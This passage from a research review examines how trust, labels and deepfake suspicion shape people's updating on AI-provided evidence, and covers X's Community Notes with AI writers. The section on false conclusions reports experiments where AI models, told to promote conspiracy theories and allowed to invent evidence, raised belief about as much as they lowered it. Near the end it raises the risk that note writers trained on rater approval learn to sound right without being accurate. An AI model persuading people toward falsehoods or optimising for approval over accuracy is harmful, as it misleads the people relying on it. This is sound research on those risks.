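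Labels seem to matter less for a short written message than for a conversation about vaccines. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages about four policy proposals did not differ significantly in persuasiveness whether they were labelled as AI-written, as human-written or not at all.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's result on perceived neutrality deserves more weight than Goel's null result or Ballot and colleagues' ratings, because DiGiuseppe and Robison changed how biased the AI seemed, while the other two studies only measured people's opinions of it.

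### Arguments for false conclusions

If people who distrust an AI still learn from its arguments, they can also be misled by them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. An AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and it was allowed to invent evidence unless told otherwise. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments false.

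| AI system | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

GPT-5.2 was the exception. It usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, and so lowered belief by 14 points. The other models were about as effective at promoting the false theory as at arguing against it, although in the first experiment very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against it. So when an AI persuades people who distrust it, that isn't evidence that it is telling the truth.

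People who trusted AI more shifted their views further in whichever direction it argued, as the model predicts. Frequent AI users shifted their views less than others did.

Arguing with an AI didn't help people judge whether to trust it. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose slightly more among people the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory than among those it had argued out of one. Those argued into one also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and its manner as more cooperative.

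Fact-checking would have given people limited protection, because accurate claims could also mislead them. About 23% of the checkable claims standard GPT-4o made for conspiracy theories were false, but the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average. As with the hundred budget items, an AI can find plenty of true facts about most famous events that look suspicious together. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the effect by roughly two thirds, partly because it then failed to argue for the theory at all in about 15% of conversations.

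After an AI had promoted a theory to participants, the researchers told them it might have lied, then had them talk to a second AI that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started, so participants moved a long way towards the second AI's account even after learning that the first might have deceived them. The researchers didn't measure belief between the admission and the second conversation, so the admission itself may have caused part of the fall.

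A general warning seems to protect people less than a specific rebuttal does. In two experiments with 1,223 people, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that a warning lowered trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article, whereas rebutting the article did. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings clearly weakened accurate arguments, so there is little reason to think that making people suspicious of AI will help them tell good arguments from bad ones.

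Arguing against a conspiracy theory changed what people would say in public more than arguing for it did, and this gap was larger than the gap for their private beliefs. In the last of the four conspiracy experiments, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When the AI had argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok had argued for it, that share rose by 4 to 9 points. If people behave this way on real platforms, the false beliefs they pick up from an AI will spread less than you would expect from their private ratings.

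## Does the possibility of AI fakes discredit genuine evidence?

Ann could look up the grant for rural hospitals, but a leaked video is harder to check, and many viewers can't tell by looking whether an AI made it. Utah Valley University's *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026) reports that 58.7% of participants mistook synthetic videos for real ones. People who said they were extremely familiar with deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings of real people) were no better at identifying them than people with no familiarity. Viewers who can't tell from the video itself have to judge by how common they think fakes are and how plausible the scene seems.

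### How suspicion weakens a real recording

Suppose a leaked recording has the finance minister telling colleagues that the budget cuts hospital funding. Genuine recordings of this sort point the right way 80% of the time, since ministers can be mistaken or lie. A fake says whatever its maker wanted, so assume it is equally likely to point either way. If a viewer gives the recording a probability *q* of being fake, its likelihood ratio is

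$$\frac{0.8(1-q) + 0.5q}{0.2(1-q) + 0.5q}$$

The table shows what happens to someone who starts at 0.50 and hears either one recording that points to a cut or four independent ones.

| Suspected chance that each is fake | Likelihood ratio of each | Credence after one | Credence after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.80 | above 0.99 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

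The viewer's suspicion weakens the evidence even if all four recordings are genuine in every row. But the ratio never falls below 1, so a general suspicion of recordings makes people learn less from them without moving their beliefs away from what the recordings show.

Suppose there is also a second recording, in which the minister assures hospital managers that their money is safe. Someone who suspects both recordings equally stays at 0.50, however suspicious they are. But suppose Ann thinks the first has a 10% chance of being fake and the second a 90% chance, while Ben thinks the reverse. Ann rises to 0.75 and Ben falls to 0.25, although they agree about what each recording would show if it were genuine. They polarize in the same way as people who trust different chatbots that contradict each other. If both recordings had pointed to a cut, the same suspicions would have raised both people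 to 0.79.

A recording can count against its own content in one way. Suppose Ben is sure that the minister's opponents forged a clip of her, and he thinks they would have released a real recording if one existed. The forged clip is then some evidence that she never said it. Merely thinking that fakes are common is not enough for this.

### How common are fakes?

The rates measured in at least one election were lower than those in the bottom half of the table. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that deepfakes drew 0.5% of views on X, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1%.

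We can't infer that *q* is 0.001 for a recording of a minister, because most of the other content people viewed was nothing like it. Genuine footage of politicians embarrassing themselves is also rare. If it drew 0.4% of views, fakes would account for a fifth of the views of such clips, and the ratio for our recording would be about 2.8. The Canadian figures also omit any fakes that the researchers' detection method missed.

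The rate also differs between occasions, and was presumably much higher during the Iran war than in Canada. In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) disagrees with the philosopher Don Fallis and argues that deepfakes don't necessarily discredit all videos. That seems right, because viewers can have reasons to trust one recording that don't apply to another.

People used such reasons in a dispute in Sudan. A public figure named Ardol posted that a circulating recording of him was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), which classes the recording as an alleged rather than actual deepfake, found that most commenters rejected his claim. They thought AI couldn't produce the insider jokes, local jargon and voice. Some told him he wasn't important enough for anyone to bother faking, which is a good argument for a low *q*. The argument about jokes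 and jargon will get weaker as AI improves. People who comment on a politician's post are also an unusual sample, and the reasons they gave don't show whether they divided along political lines.

### Politicians who call a true story fake

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for what a guilty person gains when the existence of fakes makes a false denial more believable. The American mayor Jim Fouts called tapes of himself making derogatory comments "phony, engineered tapes" although experts had confirmed they were genuine.

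In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real scandals fake. They ran five experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants either read about (11,820) or watched a video of (3,467) a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or falsely claimed that the story was fake. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and the other blamed political opponents.

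The table shows how much each claim raised support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with no response. The text figures combine all four experiments.

| Claim | Scandal in text | Scandal on video, February 2021 | Scandal on video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's hard to know what is true | +0.17 | no clear change | no clear change |
| My opponents are behind this | +0.21 | no clear change | +0.14 |

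The gains in the text column are large for a single statement. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read about the scandal but read no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim.

But claims of fakery worked best against written stories, which can be invented without AI. When people could watch the politician speak, calling the video a deepfake gained support in only one of four tests. The denials also differed slightly, since the politician called the written story untrue but called the video a deepfake. The deepfake claim may sound less plausible because it implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one.

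It is also unclear how much of the gain came from mentioning fakes. In another of the experiments, a claim of misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did, but by only 0.06 more than a plain denial, which politicians were already using long before deepfakes. The 0.06 difference could easily be due to chance.

Three experiments found no clear change in whether people believed the scandal. The last asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and the share who believed it fell from 44% to about 35%. If we treat 0.44 and 0.35 as one person's credences, the denial had a likelihood ratio of about 0.7. A Bayesian would respond like that if guilty politicians were 70% as likely as innocent ones to call a story fake, which isn't absurd. Some of the gain in support probably had nothing to do with belief, and some people may have liked a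 politician who fought back.

The false claims raised support for the politician in both parties. Blaming the other side raised it by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the other party. The claims didn't reduce trust in the media, but that trust was already low, and a single denial is a weak test of the effect of years of denials.

### A newer test with video

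Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) suspected in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* that video no longer protects people from false denials. In early 2024, they showed 182 German-speaking participants real footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words. They asked participants to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake.

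On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the politicians' leadership ability more than a point higher after the deepfake claim than after the apology. The claim also made people more inclined to think the video was manipulated, with average ratings of 5.2 instead of 4.1 for one politician and 4.1 instead of 3.3 for the other.

This is decent evidence that a false claim can cast doubt on real footage. It is much weaker evidence about how much politicians gain, because the study had no group in which the politician stayed silent. Apologizing for being drunk at work presumably hurts a politician's ratings, so part of the difference may come from that harm. In the researchers' own analysis, the belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference in leadership ratings.

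Even after reading the politician's apology for one video, people gave it an average rating of 4.1, where 4 meant "undecided" about whether it was manipulated. Few of them would have had any partisan reason to protect a Texas state legislator. Their uncertainty looks like general doubt, though the slurred speech may also have made the clip seem odd.

### Whose footage do people disbelieve?

The best evidence for selective doubt comes from a survey of 5,724 Americans that Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger ran in autumn 2020. Participants looked through eight news clips and tried to pick out the deepfakes. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) reports that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the video showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. Washington University in St. Louis gives figures for two of the authentic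 clips in *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

| Authentic clip | Republicans who thought it was real | Democrats who thought it was real |
|---|---|---|
| Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president | 50% | 20% |
| Trump urging caution over COVID | 81% | 58% |

Party made more difference to how people judged authentic clips than to how they judged deepfakes. Genuine evidence therefore suffered most from the disagreement.

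But both of these clips are good for Republicans, so the figures don't by themselves show polarization. Suppose both clips were evidence on a single question, such as which party's leaders behave better, and each viewer's suspicion matched their party's figures. In the earlier calculation, a Republican would go from 0.50 to 0.84 and a Democrat from 0.50 to 0.72. A gap opens between them, but both move the same way. To polarize people, the set would also need clips that are good for Democrats and that Republicans doubt more readily. The researchers say that people in each party did doubt clips that were good for the other party more readily, so a mixed news feed could well polarize people.

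As with fact-checks, these percentages can't separate motivated reasoning from reasonable doubt, because a Democrat who thought Obama would never say such a thing had a reason to suspect the clip. People also learned from the task that deepfakes were around, which would make them more suspicious than they are while scrolling at home.

These results fit with those of Schiff and colleagues better than they seem to. Barari and colleagues compared how suspicious supporters of the two parties were of a clip, whereas Schiff and colleagues measured how much a false denial changed people's views from wherever they started. The two groups can start far apart and still shift by similar amounts in the same direction. On this reading, the division over genuine footage is selective and mostly exists before the politician says anything, and the denial adds a smaller amount of doubt in both groups. AI video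 has improved enormously since 2020, and both experiments are worth repeating with viewers who know that.

### Labels that say "AI-generated"

If people can't spot fakes, platforms could label them. But the label could also discredit true content made with AI, or make people suspicious of everything else.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The headlines came from true and false news stories and were either the originals or written by ChatGPT from the same article. In the first experiment, an AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for a label that said "False". The AI label lowered ratings about equally for true and false headlines, so it did not help people tell them apart. Ratings fell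 as much for human-written headlines wrongly labeled as AI-generated.

People seem to have assumed that AI wrote the whole article unsupervised. When participants in the second experiment were told that AI had only polished the text, or had drafted it from a journalist's sources, the label made no detectable difference.

The labels didn't make people more doubtful of unlabelled headlines or lower their trust in the news. This suggests that labels don't cause general doubt, but an experiment with 16 headlines can't show the effect of seeing labels every day for months.

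*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* found no such loss with arguments about policy. Its 1,601 participants moved about 10 points towards the message on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Nearly everyone believed the label, but it didn't significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was, and party made no detectable difference.

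The two results are only a few points apart, and there are good reasons for them to differ. A policy message gives readers reasons they can judge for themselves, while a headline doesn't. The policy label also credited an "expert AI model", which sounds much better than "Generated by Artificial Intelligence". The researchers deliberately chose topics that don't divide the parties, such as pay for college athletes, so we can learn little from the experiment about labels on a bitterly partisan message.

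Images should be different again, because in the calculation above, a viewer who believes the label should set *q* to 1 and learn nothing from the picture. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans posts with misleading AI-made images. In their first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by only 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for a label saying the media was manipulated. The AI label also had little effect on whether people said they would share the post. All the images were misleading, so the experiments didn't measure how much mislabelling a genuine photograph as AI-generated would reduce belief in it.

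*The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) reports that deepfake videos influenced even participants who said they believed a warning and knew the video was fake. Labeled deepfakes may have influenced other people because they didn't notice the label or didn't believe it.

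## Which ways of presenting AI evidence depend least on trust?

Labels and warnings tell people where an item came from and leave them to decide how far to trust it. X's Community Notes leaves less of that decision to them. Volunteers write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, but human raters still decide which ones appear.

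In theory, this should help most with readers who distrust AI. Suppose Ann gives a claim a probability of 0.70 and Ben gives it 0.30, and an AI-written note calls it false. If her trust in the AI is 0.2 and his is 0.8, the note alone would move them to 0.61 and 0.05, as in the earlier example. Now suppose raters on each reader's own side approve the note, and both readers think such raters approve 40% of notes that reject false claims and 10% of notes that reject true ones. The approval multiplies each reader's odds that the claim is true by a further 1/4, so Ann falls to 0.28 and Ben to 0.01. The gap between them narrows from 0.40 to 0.27 instead of widening.

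The way X selects community notes can increase trust only among readers who know how it works and believe X follows it. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* found that participants trusted notes more than plain warning flags largely because notes explain what is wrong with a post, a benefit that doesn't depend on who approved them.

### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

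X doesn't ask raters about their politics. It infers who disagrees with whom from their past ratings, using a model that *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced under the system's original name. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and the model predicts it as

$$\text{rating} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's, so it is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they aren't. The main requirement for a note to appear is an $i_n$ of at least 0.40.

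Suppose $\mu + i_u$ is 0.4 for everyone, and raters have a viewpoint of either −1 (left) or +1 (right).

| | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Helpfulness ($i_n$) | Viewpoint ($f_n$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Note B | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

If 90 of note B's 100 raters are on the right, its overall average is 0.92, higher than note A's 0.85. Both notes would probably have passed the majority rule that X used until February 2022, which showed a note if at least 84% of raters found it helpful. Under the new model, only note A passes, because the model attributes much of note B's support to the note's viewpoint.

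The real model also pulls every score towards zero until enough ratings come in. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) calculates that this is like giving each note about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. Note A would then need 72 ratings to appear. Laprevotte also found that about a third of the notes that failed only the helpfulness threshold had good enough ratings but too few of them.

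It is less clear whether the new rule chose better notes than the majority rule. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the months before and after the change. Raters became less divided into two camps, although they also rated each other's notes more negatively. Independent evaluators scored 80 notes from each period. The later notes averaged 28.8 and the earlier ones 15.5, but the difference could be due to chance. X was also growing and changing in other ways at the time.

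### How raters judged AI-written notes

From November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI system that wrote fact-checking notes on X. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was worth writing and, if so, wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters could see which notes were AI-written because X labelled them.

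| Raters' viewpoint | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups preferred the AI notes to the human notes on average. But the left rated the AI notes 6 points higher than the right did, while the two sides rated the human notes almost equally.

Despite the better ratings, only 13% of the AI notes appeared under posts, compared with 18% of the human ones. AI writers can't start until enough users have flagged a post, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, a median of 22 against 51 for human notes. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, about 28% of the AI notes and 27% of the human notes appeared. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18,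 but the share that would have appeared did not differ significantly.

The advantage also looks smaller when the same person rates an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71% of these comparisons the rater gave both notes the same score, and in the rest the rater scored the AI note higher 54% of the time. AI notes therefore seem at least as acceptable as human ones, and perhaps slightly more. These results come from one AI writer, though, and its notes did no better than human ones on posts about AI-generated content.

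Li and Bakker measured whether people approved of the notes, and nobody checked whether the notes were accurate. The AI notes were longer and cited Reuters nearly five times as often, which could have made them more accurate or only more impressive.

This matters because X rewards AI writers for raters' approval. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by the team that runs the system, explains that each AI writer's daily limit depends on the share of its notes that raters accept minus the share they reject. A writer at 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one at 20% can submit 500. The team's own AI writer, which uses a version of Grok trained on what people had found helpful, wrote 52% of all the notes that appeared in June 2026.

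Training the AI on raters' approval should improve its accuracy as long as raters check the sources. If they don't, it will teach the AI to write notes that merely sound right to both sides. Human-written notes give some reassurance, since Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the COVID vaccine notes examined were entirely accurate. But one system now writes half the notes, so its mistakes could recur across thousands of posts, and raters would have to catch them.

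### Late notes and missing notes

About 9% of proposed notes appear, according to Laprevotte, and they appear on average 26 hours after the post. Bertani and colleagues put the half-life of reposts at about six hours, so most people who see a misleading post see it without a note. AI has helped increase the supply of notes, and Miller and colleagues report that the number appearing each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. But rating the notes also takes time. For health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) found that six or seven hours typically passed before anyone proposed a note, and another six or seven before raters reached a verdict.

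A more basic objection is that requiring approval from both sides leaves true but divisive corrections unpublished. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, argue this using 1.9 million notes and data on political views in 13 countries. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, found publication rates that fit this objection: 27% for notes about scams, 7% for notes about elections or immigration, and 6% for notes about Israel and Gaza.

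These rates don't show how many of the missing notes were accurate, since people may also write worse notes about elections. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never appeared. About 90% of all proposed notes never appear, so accurate election notes may have appeared more often than notes in general. The objection still holds, because a system that withholds about three quarters of accurate corrections on a subject can't be the only safeguard there.

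Raters' distrust of institutions can also affect which notes appear. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second divide among raters, besides left versus right, and interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Among heavily rated notes that barely split left from right, 71.5% of those that didn't split raters along this second line either appeared, compared with 11.7% of those that split them most. Some of the notes that didn't appear may have been less helpful. But people who distrust a health agency will be hard to persuade with a note that relies on its word, even if the note is correct.

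A missing note can also mislead readers. Suppose 10% of false posts and no true ones get a note. A missing note then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, which would raise a reader's belief that a post is true from 0.50 to 0.53. A reader who thinks notes catch 80% of false posts would use a ratio of 5 and raise that belief to 0.83. Platforms could reduce this mistake by telling readers how many posts never get a note.

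*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that ambiguous statements got no more support across groups than clear ones in four public discussions on Pol.is, a site where people vote on one another's statements. This suggests that a note may not gain approval by being vague enough for each side to read in what it likes. But the statements were mostly proposals for what to do, so the result may not carry over to fact-checks.

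### Rewriting the news in calmer language

AI can also reword existing evidence. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite ten opinion headlines from the liberal network MSNBC. In the first experiment, the model only replaced charged words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism", and 176 conservatives rated a mix of original and rewritten headlines. In the second, the model could rephrase whole headlines in a style meant to suit conservatives, and 176 conservatives and 172 liberals rated them. Feroz and Kunst also had the model simulate each participant to test whether it could predict the results. The table shows the change in points on seven-point scales.

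| | Word swaps: people | Word swaps: simulated | Rephrasing: people | Rephrasing: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | no clear change | +0.27 | +0.27 | +0.32 |
| Tells the whole story | no clear change | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.35 |
| Open to its perspective | no clear change | +0.29 | +0.19 | +0.26 |
| Biased against my side | no clear change | −0.44 | −0.16 | −0.48 |

Rephrasing raised trust by 0.37 points among conservatives and 0.16 among liberals, so softening the headlines didn't put off the network's own audience. Rephrasing worked best on people with little trust in the media, whereas most of the methods in earlier sections worked least well on people who distrusted the source.

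The simulated readers wrongly predicted that word swaps would work, and they predicted about three times the real effect of rephrasing on perceived bias. Five other OpenAI models also predicted that word swaps would work. Three of the six models wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly to rephrasing. A publisher who relied on such simulations could easily adopt a change that has no effect.

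The experiments don't show that anyone became better informed. In one headline, an executive order went from being "a license to discriminate" to being "viewed as permitting discrimination". The second statement is easier to accept partly because it claims less. Conservatives who compared the two versions of each headline thought the factual claims had changed in 38% of cases. It is doubtful that readers gain by trusting a weaker claim more, particularly if the stronger one was true.

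### Other ways to present an AI's answer

**Hiding the model's name** would remove one cause of disagreement, since Democrats and Republicans responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok. But it also hides useful information. Suppose one chatbot deserves a trust of 0.8 and another 0.2. Readers who know which chatbot they are reading should lower their belief in a claim from 0.50 to 0.10 if the better one says "false", and to 0.40 if the worse one does. Without the names, they should lower it to 0.25 in both cases. They would agree more, but they would update too little on the better chatbot's answers and too much on the worse one's. Hiding names improves accuracy only if people's opinions of the brands are worse than no opinion, which may be true of Grok, whose public image is a poor guide to its answers.

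**Citing sources that both sides accept** lets readers rely on the source instead of the AI. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research in which the odds that a rater found a note helpful were 2.3 times as high if it linked to an outside source, while raters thought less of notes linking to heavily biased sources on either side. Note writers chose their own links, so notes that were better for other reasons may also have had better links. Citing such sources should make people more accurate if the source supports the claim and they can check that it does. On some subjects, though, half the audience may reject the most accurate source, and an AI that avoided it for that reason would be giving up accuracy to gain approval.

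**Showing several models' answers together**, so that readers needn't depend on any one model, can polarize readers when the answers contradict each other, as in the example of Grok and Perplexity. Matching answers are weaker evidence than they look. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested something similar by showing people separate parts of one AI system's advice. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the parts agreed, but people followed it more when the parts agreed. Matching answers from several models would probably make readers more confident and their views more alike without making them more accurate.

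**Letting people choose a like-minded AI** should increase trust on both sides, and most liberals and conservatives chose one when they had the option. Suppose Ann and Ben both start with a 0.50 probability that a claim is true, and each trusts their own chatbot at 0.8. If both chatbots say "false", both people fall to 0.10. With a shared chatbot that they trusted at 0.5, they would have fallen only to 0.25. But if their own chatbots contradict each other, one person ends at 0.90 and the other at 0.10. The design is safe only if the chatbots differ in tone but agree on the facts, and someone would have to keep checking that they do.

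**Publishing accuracy records** has the strongest case in theory, because a record should raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones, but the direct evidence is weaker. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy strongly predicted how much work they delegated to it, and that people who generally trust automation started with higher estimates of its accuracy. The study used simulated tasks, so it doesn't show that a published score would change anyone's mind about a political claim.

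A single overall score could also mislead people. Suppose a chatbot gets 89 of 90 easy claims right and 6 of 10 politically disputed ones, so its overall accuracy is 95%. If it calls a disputed claim false, a reader who had given the claim a 50% chance of being true and relied on the overall score would lower that to 5%. The chatbot's record on disputed claims justifies lowering it only to 40%. Publishers would therefore need to report accuracy on disputed claims separately and have those answers graded by people both sides accept, perhaps chosen the way X chooses its notes. But the claims such a panel could agree on might well be the easier ones.
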